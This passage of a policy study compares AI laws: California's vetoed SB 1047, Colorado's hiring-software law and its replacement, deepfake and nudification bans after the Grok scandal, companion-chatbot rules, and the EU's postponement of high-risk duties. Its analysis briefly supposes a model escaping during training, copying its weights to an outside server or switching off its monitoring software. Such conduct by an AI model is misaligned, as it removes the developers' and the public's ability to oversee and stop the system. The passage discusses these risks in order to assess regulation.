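1. Before training began, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and under what conditions it would shut the model down.
2. Before using the model for anything except training and evaluation, or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm. It also had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
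3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could neither use the model nor release it.
4. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The second and third steps cover internal deployment much more clearly than the EU's rules do. If an unreleased model writes code for its developer's other products, the developer is using it for something besides training and evaluation, even if no one ever sells the model.

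The "full shutdown" requirement would have made developers able to stop training and turn off only the copies of a model under their control. The Assembly committee reassured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". A shutdown would therefore have been useful only before a model escaped to someone else's servers.

The developer would normally have decided when to use it. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, damages or a fine. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

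The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, among others. The board would have approved the state's regulations on compute thresholds and audits, and its guidance on preventing critical harms, but it could not have inspected a company or ordered a halt. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that an earlier version proposed a Frontier Model Division to oversee and enforce the rules. Under the final text, the board would have had the expertise, the attorney general could have obtained the information, and a court could have ordered a halt, so still no single institution would have been responsible for the risk.

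Four cases show how little the two bills overlapped:

| Case | Colorado's SB 24-205 | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| A small program that ranks job applicants | Duties for its developer and for the employer | None |
| A chatbot built on a very large model, which an employer uses to rank applicants | Duties mainly for the employer | Duties for the model's developer, whatever the employer does |
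| The same model before release, writing code for its developer | None | Duties for the developer |
| A small model that designs toxic chemicals | None | None |

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) faulted the bill for applying stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

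Newsom's three criteria (high-risk environments, critical decisions and personal data) come from laws on how AI is used. A résumé screener makes critical decisions, and hospital software meets all three. But SB 1047 was a bill about models, and the criteria would have excluded most of the harms it was meant to prevent. Someone at home who asks a model for help with a pathogen is not working in a high-risk environment, makes no decision about another person and needs no personal data. A model that escapes during training has not been deployed anywhere.

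The remark about basic functions is also misleading about the burden. The duties applied to the model, so a developer would not have needed a new protocol for each task that customers gave it. The remark still contains a fair objection. Wang and colleagues argue that technical triggers in general also cover harmless models that happen to be large.

Newsom opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He also argued that a law on only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. Kolt's example of the drug-discovery model that designed toxic agents supports this argument. But it is a reason to cover more models, and a test based on high-risk settings would probably have missed that model too.

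Newsom also objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed on "specific, known risks". Most of those concerned deepfakes and digital likeness, according to a technology policy institute's statement reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). Demanding evidence is reasonable, but it favors regulating harms that have already happened, as the European Commission's criteria for adding high-risk uses did. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The test records and incident reports that SB 1047 required would have supplied some of the evidence he wanted.

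We can't tell from the veto message how much each reason, or the lobbying, influenced the decision. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry to defeat the bill. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Meta had a particular reason for concern because it publishes its models. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for copies that others had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

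The bill's supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the youth group Encode Justice. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement with Economic Security California Action, they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The Assembly committee had described the bill's requirements as "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments largely matched what developers already claimed to do.

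In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law for frontier developers that also relied on training compute, which suggests that his objection about high-risk settings was not decisive. The strictness of SB 1047 and the opposition of large companies probably mattered more. Still, the argument that regulation should depend on how AI is used gave Newsom a respectable public reason to oppose a rule for models without denying that catastrophic risks exist.

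The veto also bears on the disagreement between Kolt and Kaminski about why laws omit the power to stop a dangerous system. As Kolt would predict, legislators who were thinking about frontier models wrote a bill that banned unreasonably risky use and required a kill switch, which Kaminski had found missing elsewhere. California ended 2024 without these tools because the governor vetoed the bill after both houses had passed it, and neither Kolt's account nor Kaminski's explains that outcome.

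### Delay and a lawsuit in Colorado

The National Law Review reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before its effective date of February 1, 2026.

Industry groups sent them suggestions. In December 2024 the software association BSA (2024) proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if someone had specifically designed or modified it to make consequential decisions. This would have replaced Colorado's test of actual use with one close to the EU's test of intended purpose. The employer who asked a general chatbot to rank résumés would probably have had no duties under that wording. Legislators could not agree on this or any other substantive change. They only postponed the law to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

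On April 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated freedom of speech by pushing developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the law was too vague and burdened commerce between states, and that its exception for diversity denied people equal protection by allowing discrimination against some groups.

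The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that companies would inevitably find disparities in their results and feel pressure to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) links this step to a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. Legislators passed a replacement, SB 26-189, with broad support from both parties, and Polis signed it on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) notes that legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. No court had ruled on the constitutional claims by mid-November, so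 the law's replacement doesn't show that it was unconstitutional.

### One rejected applicant under both laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, and no longer refers to high-risk AI. It keeps seven of the eight fields and drops legal services. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), Colorado also removed the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures.

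Suppose a Denver company with 400 employees buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and the company's recruiter interviews only those above 70. One applicant gets 61, partly because the data wrongly show a two-year gap in her employment. The program also gives women lower scores on average than equally qualified men, though nobody there has noticed.

| Stage | 2024 law | 2026 law |
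|---|---|---|
| Before the company uses the program | The vendor explains how it tested for bias, and the company assesses the risk of discrimination every year | The vendor describes intended uses, types of training data and known limits |
| Before the decision | The company tells the applicant that it uses the program, and for what purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After the rejection | The company gives the principal reasons, the program's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, the company describes the decision and the program's role, and she can ask for details of the data |
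| The wrong work history | She can correct it | She can correct it, but has no right to correct the score itself |
| A second look | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| The lower scores for women | The company must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and report any it discovers | The law sets no duty to look for discrimination or report it, though older discrimination law still applies |
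| Enforcement | The attorney general can demand the impact assessment and sue | Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to allow 60 days to fix a violation before suing |

The applicant has similar remedies under both laws for the mistake in her work history. She is much worse off if the real problem is the bias against women. She can learn from her letter that the program played a role, but not that women as a group score lower. Only a comparison of many people would show that, as with COMPAS and the hospital software. Colorado kept the rights that a person can exercise alone but dropped the assessments that might have revealed the kind of bias that made those cases famous.

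PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes a more favorable view, that the state shifted its attention from the technology to real-world outcomes. Some provisions did become stronger. Under the 2026 law, meaningful human review requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the underlying evidence, and does not simply default to the program's output. The law applies to organizations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. But an employer that rejects 5,000 applicants may well argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable, and the outcomes the law makes visible are individual rejections rather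 than patterns across groups.

The changes weakened protections more in healthcare than in hiring. Healthcare remains on the list of fields, but the main duties no longer apply to organizations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which covers most American hospitals and health insurers. Patients get a general notice that their hospital uses advanced technologies, and further information if an automated tool helps decide whether they qualify for financial assistance. Software that picks patients for extra nursing, like the program in Obermeyer's study, would mostly be exempt from the main duties. Hospitals still have the full set of duties when they use a program to decide which nurses to hire. The 2024 law had a narrower exemption, for recommendations that needed a health professional to carry them out and that were not high-risk.

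The 2026 law also keeps an exemption for developers of general-purpose systems. A chatbot's developer has no duties under the law if it does not market or configure the chatbot for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. The EU Council's 2022 draft offered much the same exemption.

### Who will enforce the replacement

The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. That time had to cover writing the rules and supervising employers, lenders, landlords and government agencies across the state. The office has authority over hiring software, but with so little staff time it could hardly assess many programs itself.

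The office published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised version in October. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the August draft explains when AI "materially influences" a decision and what a rejected person must be told. The office also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise doesn't bind the office and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer and child-protection organizations asked for stronger rules.

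The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement will probably start later because the April court order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request. If the attorney general's office adopted the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI could file as late as January 28, and the judge would then need time to rule. In that case, unless the court changes its order, companies would face no penalty under the law for violations in January.

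### Familiar harms were not enough

In Colorado, as in New York City, lawmakers' focus on hiring did not lead to strong rules on hiring. Familiar cases helped lawmakers pass a statute, but they were not enough to overcome opposition from the companies that would have had to comply. SB 1047 met the same kind of opposition, though its subject was quite different. It would have applied to a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's law affected employers, banks, landlords and software vendors throughout the state, and so may have drawn more opponents.

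Geography also helps explain the different choices, independently of how legislators pictured AI. California is home to most of the leading developers. Colorado has many employers that buy hiring software but few companies that could train a frontier model, so its legislators had little reason to write rules for one. They could in theory have spent the two years they took to revise SB 24-205 on frontier risks, but there is no sign that they would have.

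Targeting a familiar harm, discrimination, made SB 24-205 easier to attack in one respect. xAI and the federal government could argue that preventing discrimination required companies to take race and sex into account. They could not have made that argument against SB 1047, whose duties were unrelated to race or sex.

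## 2017 to 2026: laws written for deepfakes and companion chatbots

Unlike laws on hiring software, which regulate decisions about people, deepfake laws regulate content. They ban certain images and recordings, require labels on others, or make websites take them down. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 began posting pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses. Politicians soon also worried about fabricated recordings of candidates released just before an election, but sexual deepfakes have remained far more common. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that up to 95 percent of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography and that 99 percent of deepfake pornography targets women.

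A label may help against a fake speech, which does damage if voters believe it, but it does almost nothing for the person depicted in a fake nude, who is humiliated even when everyone knows the image is fake.

### The first state laws

In July 2019 Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fabricated images. That September Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California followed in October with two laws. AB 730 let candidates sue over unlabeled deceptive recordings distributed maliciously within 60 days of an election, and AB 602 let people sue over fabricated sexual material depicting them.

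These laws applied to people who made or spread deepfakes and required nothing of the software's developers. That made sense in 2019, when hobbyists ran free face-swapping programs on their own computers and there was often no company to regulate.

### Election deepfakes in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris call herself a "diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws. AB 2839 extended the restricted period to 120 days before an election and required a label even on parody. AB 2655 made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content after a complaint.

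Kohls sued, and so did X and the satirical website the Babylon Bee. Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck down both laws in August 2025. AB 2839 restricted political speech because of its content, so California had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect elections. Mendez found that the state could not, because candidates can answer a false video with true information and can already sue for defamation. The label also had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and it would have filled the screen on Kohls's advertisement. Mendez struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

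Minnesota's election law has lasted longer. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it on procedural grounds, without endorsing the law. One plaintiff had waited too long to sue, and the other, Kohls, labeled his videos as parody and so had little reason to fear prosecution.

Laws on intimate images have done much better. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counts six state high courts that upheld them against free-speech challenges. Those laws generally require proof of what the publisher knew or intended, protect identifiable people, and exempt matters of public concern. That exemption would plainly cover a parody of a presidential candidate, but not a fake nude of a classmate. American free-speech law has therefore pushed legislators toward regulating sexual deepfakes, regardless of what they feared most in 2019.

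### Labels in China and the EU

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or altering content with algorithms, took effect in January 2023 and put the duties on the companies that supply the tools. Providers must verify users' identities, screen their inputs and the system's output, and mark that output. They must also prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must register the algorithm with the government and carry out a security assessment.

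A law about fabricated content thus gave the Chinese government information about the underlying systems, which no American deepfake law provides. But the government wanted that information mainly to control what the public sees. The rules ban using these services to make fake news, but do not address the risk that a system might act outside its developer's control.

Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to add a visible label to much of their output and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads. They label a video as AI-generated if the metadata identify it as synthetic, as "possibly" generated if the metadata don't but the uploader does, and as "suspected" if the platform only detects signs of generation.

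Article 50 of the EU's final AI Act keeps the 2021 draft's disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, with a lighter version for satirical and artistic deepfakes. It also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, except in systems that only help with standard editing.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. The maximum fine for missing marks is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the Commission's guidelines let that provider rely on marks built in by the model's developer, if it can show that they work. Developers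 that want European customers therefore have a commercial reason to build them in.

The 2024 Act required labels on deepfakes but did not expressly ban sexual ones, although these were already the most common kind. The drafters had mainly guarded against deception.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, step by step

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, and President Donald Trump signed it on May 19. The Congressional Research Service explains its two parts, a set of crimes and a removal duty for online platforms. Suppose a man uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it on a social network:

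1. **The crime.** Prosecutors must prove that he knowingly published a realistic "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without her consent, and that he meant to harm her or did so. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and does not show something she had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. He faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Merely threatening to publish the fake can bring 18 months.
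2. **The request.** The woman sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication.
3. **The removal.** The platform must take the image down as soon as possible and within 48 hours at most. If the notice arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.
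4. **The complaint.** If the platform misses the deadline, she can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) through a website described in FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).
5. **The penalty.** The FTC (2026) can seek up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe about $53 million.

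The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and the removal requirement took effect a year later, on May 19, 2026. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week.

The act doesn't define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one other person doesn't count. Its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while its criminal provisions list digital forgeries separately, so a platform could argue that it doesn't have to remove fakes, though the FTC disagrees. Critics fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures, because the act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith and gives the person who posted it no way to object.

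The app's maker has no duties in this example, because the act applies only when someone publishes an image or threatens to. If the man had kept the picture on his phone, nobody would have broken this law.

### From Grok to Article 5

In late December 2025, Musk's company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. People used it to make large numbers of sexualized images of women and girls, which they shared directly on X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

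This fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than biased hiring software did. It was sudden, the victims were an identifiable group, and the public learned of it at the same time as policymakers. Within weeks, members of the European Parliament called for a ban. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on February 4 that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia supported one.

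The timing was also lucky for supporters of a ban. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties, so a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Bertuzzi noted doubts about whether legislators could lawfully add a new prohibition to it, but they did. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools in one stroke* (2026) dates the provisional deal to May 7, Parliament's approval to June 16, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council's approval to June 29. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, eleven months after the scandal. The EU's duties for hiring software, which the same package postponed, will apply from December 2027, nine years after the news of Amazon's recruiting tool.

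A focusing event is supposed to expose a failure of existing policy, but it is debatable whether this one did. Seck and Maier note that authorities almost immediately opened investigations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the EU's data protection regulation. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the ban with Arba Kokalari, argued that existing law left victims to seek a remedy after they had found an image. The ban was meant to stop such images "at source", in his words.

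People in the United States also disagreed about who should be held responsible for such images. According to Techdirt, by July 2026 police had arrested people who used Grok to make sexual images of children, alleged victims were suing xAI, and xAI was suing a user.

### Whether the ban covers general-purpose tools

The ban has two parts. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

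- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second condition covers general-purpose tools. The Act originally relied on intended purpose, but under this condition an innocent stated purpose is no defense.

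The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider also has to allow for the ordinary tricks that people use to get around a filter. The likely results are as follows:

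| System | Position of its provider |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs | Banned, unless it can reliably obtain and prove the consent of the person depicted |
| A general chatbot that does this on request, with no effective filter | Banned until the provider adds adequate safeguards |
| The same chatbot with up-to-date safeguards, which one user gets around | Allowed, but the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report |
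| A published model that makes such images only after a stranger retrains it | Probably allowed, since retraining is likely to count as a significant technical modification |
| A model still in development | Outside the ban |

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported a ban but objected to the fourth case, arguing that open-source developers who take sensible precautions should not be liable for what strangers do with their systems. The final text largely accommodates this objection, because the assessment of safeguards depends on the system and how its provider releases it.

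Under the AI Act, a deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, so when a teenager uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the case is a matter for national criminal law.

The ban also doesn't cover everything in the scandal that led to it. Techdirt reports that people asked Grok to put others in bikinis without their consent. The regulation excludes partly nude images of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so it would not ban an ordinary bikini picture. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate whom ComplexDiscovery quotes from another outlet, objects to another limit, that the person must be identifiable.

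The fine for a violation can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €1.4 billion, compared with €600 million for breaking the rules on models with systemic risk.

Enforcement is less impressive so far. Kitson describes national authorities as the main enforcers, but ComplexDiscovery reports that only eight member states had designated theirs by June. The AI Office would probably handle Grok instead, because the amended Act makes the office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Commission's guidance on which safeguards are adequate is still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act to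 ask Google, Apple and Meta whether apps that create sexual images without consent are available or spreading on their services.

Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology in 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates freedom of speech (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). A district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, but an appeals court temporarily blocked it on October 2 (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The six state high courts had upheld laws against people who publish images. Judges may treat a ban on the tool differently because it restricts a company before anyone has published anything.

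### Companion chatbots

Legislation on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, came about in a similar way. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

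SB 243 applies to chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots and most video game characters. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a general assistant may qualify even if its developer sells it for office work.

The company that operates the chatbot has these main duties:

- It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
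- It must have, and publish, a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.
- From July 2027 it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it made.

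Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Colorado hiring law does not give rejected applicants this right.

The duties again mostly concern particular messages, although the alleged harm built up over months. A chatbot could send every required reminder and still encourage a lonely teenager to withdraw from friends and family. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill would in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots. Like the EU's later nudification ban, AB 1064 made release depend on what a system might foreseeably do. But the EU's ban is easier to comply with because it lets a company rely on adequate safeguards.

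### What content rules can require of a developer

Rules on content can affect how a general-purpose model is built, since the safeguards for the nudification ban may include changes to training. Developers use many of the same safeguards to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. With this ban, lawmakers also went beyond requiring assessments and reports, the habit that Kaminski criticized, and prohibited something outright. However, the provider of a general tool is still the first to judge its own safeguards and needs no approval before release.

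Such rules work best when the harm is visible in the output. An evaluator can send a chatbot 10,000 requests for prohibited images and count how many it fulfills. If it fulfills ten, the developer can improve the filter and platforms can delete the images that got through, although deleting them doesn't undo all the harm to the people in them. A single loss-of-control failure might be irreversible, and it need not involve any prohibited content. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server, or switches off the software that monitors it, may produce only ordinary computer code.

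The enforcers also depend on people outside the company for information. The FTC learns of a missed deadline when a woman finds her picture online and complains, but no member of the public can report what an unreleased model did on its developer's computers. The EU's ban doesn't apply before release either, and its preamble expressly allows providers to develop the technical ability to generate images.

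Legislators could still borrow the ban's second condition for frontier risks by prohibiting the release of any system that would foreseeably copy itself to other computers, unless it had adequate safeguards. This would be stricter than Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce such risks. But to protect against a model that escapes before release, they would also have to apply the prohibition to training and internal deployment.

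## 2025 to 2026: Europe postpones its rules for hiring and healthcare

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, banned nudification systems and also postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for recruitment software would otherwise have applied.

### The new timetable

Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* lists the old and new dates for high-risk systems. The regulation did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

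| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

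Some systems will escape the duties for much longer. If a system is on the market before its duties take effect, the provider has to comply only after significantly changing the design. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later copies. A vendor that sells a résumé screener to one employer in November 2027 can therefore sell the same version to hundreds of others in 2028 and 2029 without meeting the new requirements. If it made its first sale in January 2028, every copy would have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, so the exemption will end for a city government's screener but may never end for a private company's.

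EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, points out that this rewards companies for launching before the deadline. Vendors that often redesign their software will lose the exemption fairly soon, which gives them a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the software fairer.

Job applicants still have some protection in the meantime. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and one of them stops employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Equality and data protection law also still apply. But the duties that would require vendors to look for bias before anyone complains are not yet in force.

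### Missing standards, cost and competitiveness

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued mainly that companies lacked the means to comply. The Act's requirements are general. For example, a recruitment vendor has to use "sufficiently representative" data, but the Act doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply these details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. But the standards were late, and many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

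*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the rules to the standards. Once it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, the rules would have applied six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for products, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, had wanted to keep the link to the standards. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 and can cite this delay as a precedent for another.

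Niestadt reports that the Commission also estimated its changes would save companies up to €429.5 million a year, with the delay accounting for between €68 million and €204 million. More than half of the maximum came from relaxing a duty to ensure that employees understand AI. The Commission would normally weigh such savings against the effects on applicants, borrowers and patients in an impact assessment, but it did not carry one out because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description is hard to accept for a decision about when people get legal protection, especially since the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

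Competitiveness was the wider political motive. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had warned that heavy regulation was holding European companies back, and EU leaders responded with a series of laws to simplify existing ones. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI Omnibus as a step toward a more competitive Europe. Parliament's announcement, *AI Act*, quotes Arba Kokalari telling entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

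The civil society group EDRi and its partners accept that guidance was late and authorities were short of resources, but argue that the Commission should have fixed those problems instead of reopening the law. They warn that "implementation becomes a de facto second legislative arena" if companies can contest a duty again after losing the first vote. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) feared that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person ever knowing. However, Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, found the extension reasonable, according to Niestadt.

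The critics did win one concession. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to register in a public database. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, but providers no longer have to summarize their reasons in the database or list the countries where they sell the system. New York's hiring law shows why this information matters, because outsiders could not tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law.

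### One diagnostic tool under two laws

In healthcare, the delay leaves much more regulation in place than it does in hiring, because European law already required outside checks of many medical devices. Suppose a company develops software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and tells a family doctor which patients to refer to a specialist. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the company goes through these steps:

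1. It states the software's intended purpose, which makes it a medical device, and assigns it to a risk class. Software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so the company cannot simply certify it itself.
2. It gathers clinical evidence that the software detects the disease as claimed and that the benefits outweigh the risks.
3. A notified body, usually a private certifier designated by a national authority, examines the evidence and the company's quality controls. If satisfied, it issues a certificate.
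4. After the software goes on sale, the company monitors its performance and reports serious incidents to the authorities, which can order it off the market.

As Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* explains, the need for a notified body also makes such a tool high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028 the company will have duties under both laws:

| Task | Medical-device law | What the AI Act adds |
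|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Risks to the health and safety of patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Testing | Clinical evidence that the software works as claimed | Checks of the training and test data for bias |
| Human control | Instructions and a design that reduce errors in use | A design that lets the doctor understand the software's limits and overrule it |
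| Records | A technical file and reports on performance | Automatic logs of the software's operation |
| Outside check | A notified body | Normally the same body, in the same procedure |
| Serious incidents | A report to the national authority | A separate report only for violations of fundamental rights |

The two laws overlap most on risk management, documentation and the outside check. The company can handle much of this once, because the AI Act lets it add AI risks to its existing risk and quality systems. HealthAI's *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (2026) describes joint guidance from the EU's medical-device and AI coordination bodies as the first authoritative explanation of how the laws fit together, but reports that companies still want to know how the combined assessment will work. Notified bodies that already certify devices can assess AI under the Act for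 now, but must apply for a separate designation by January 28, 2028.

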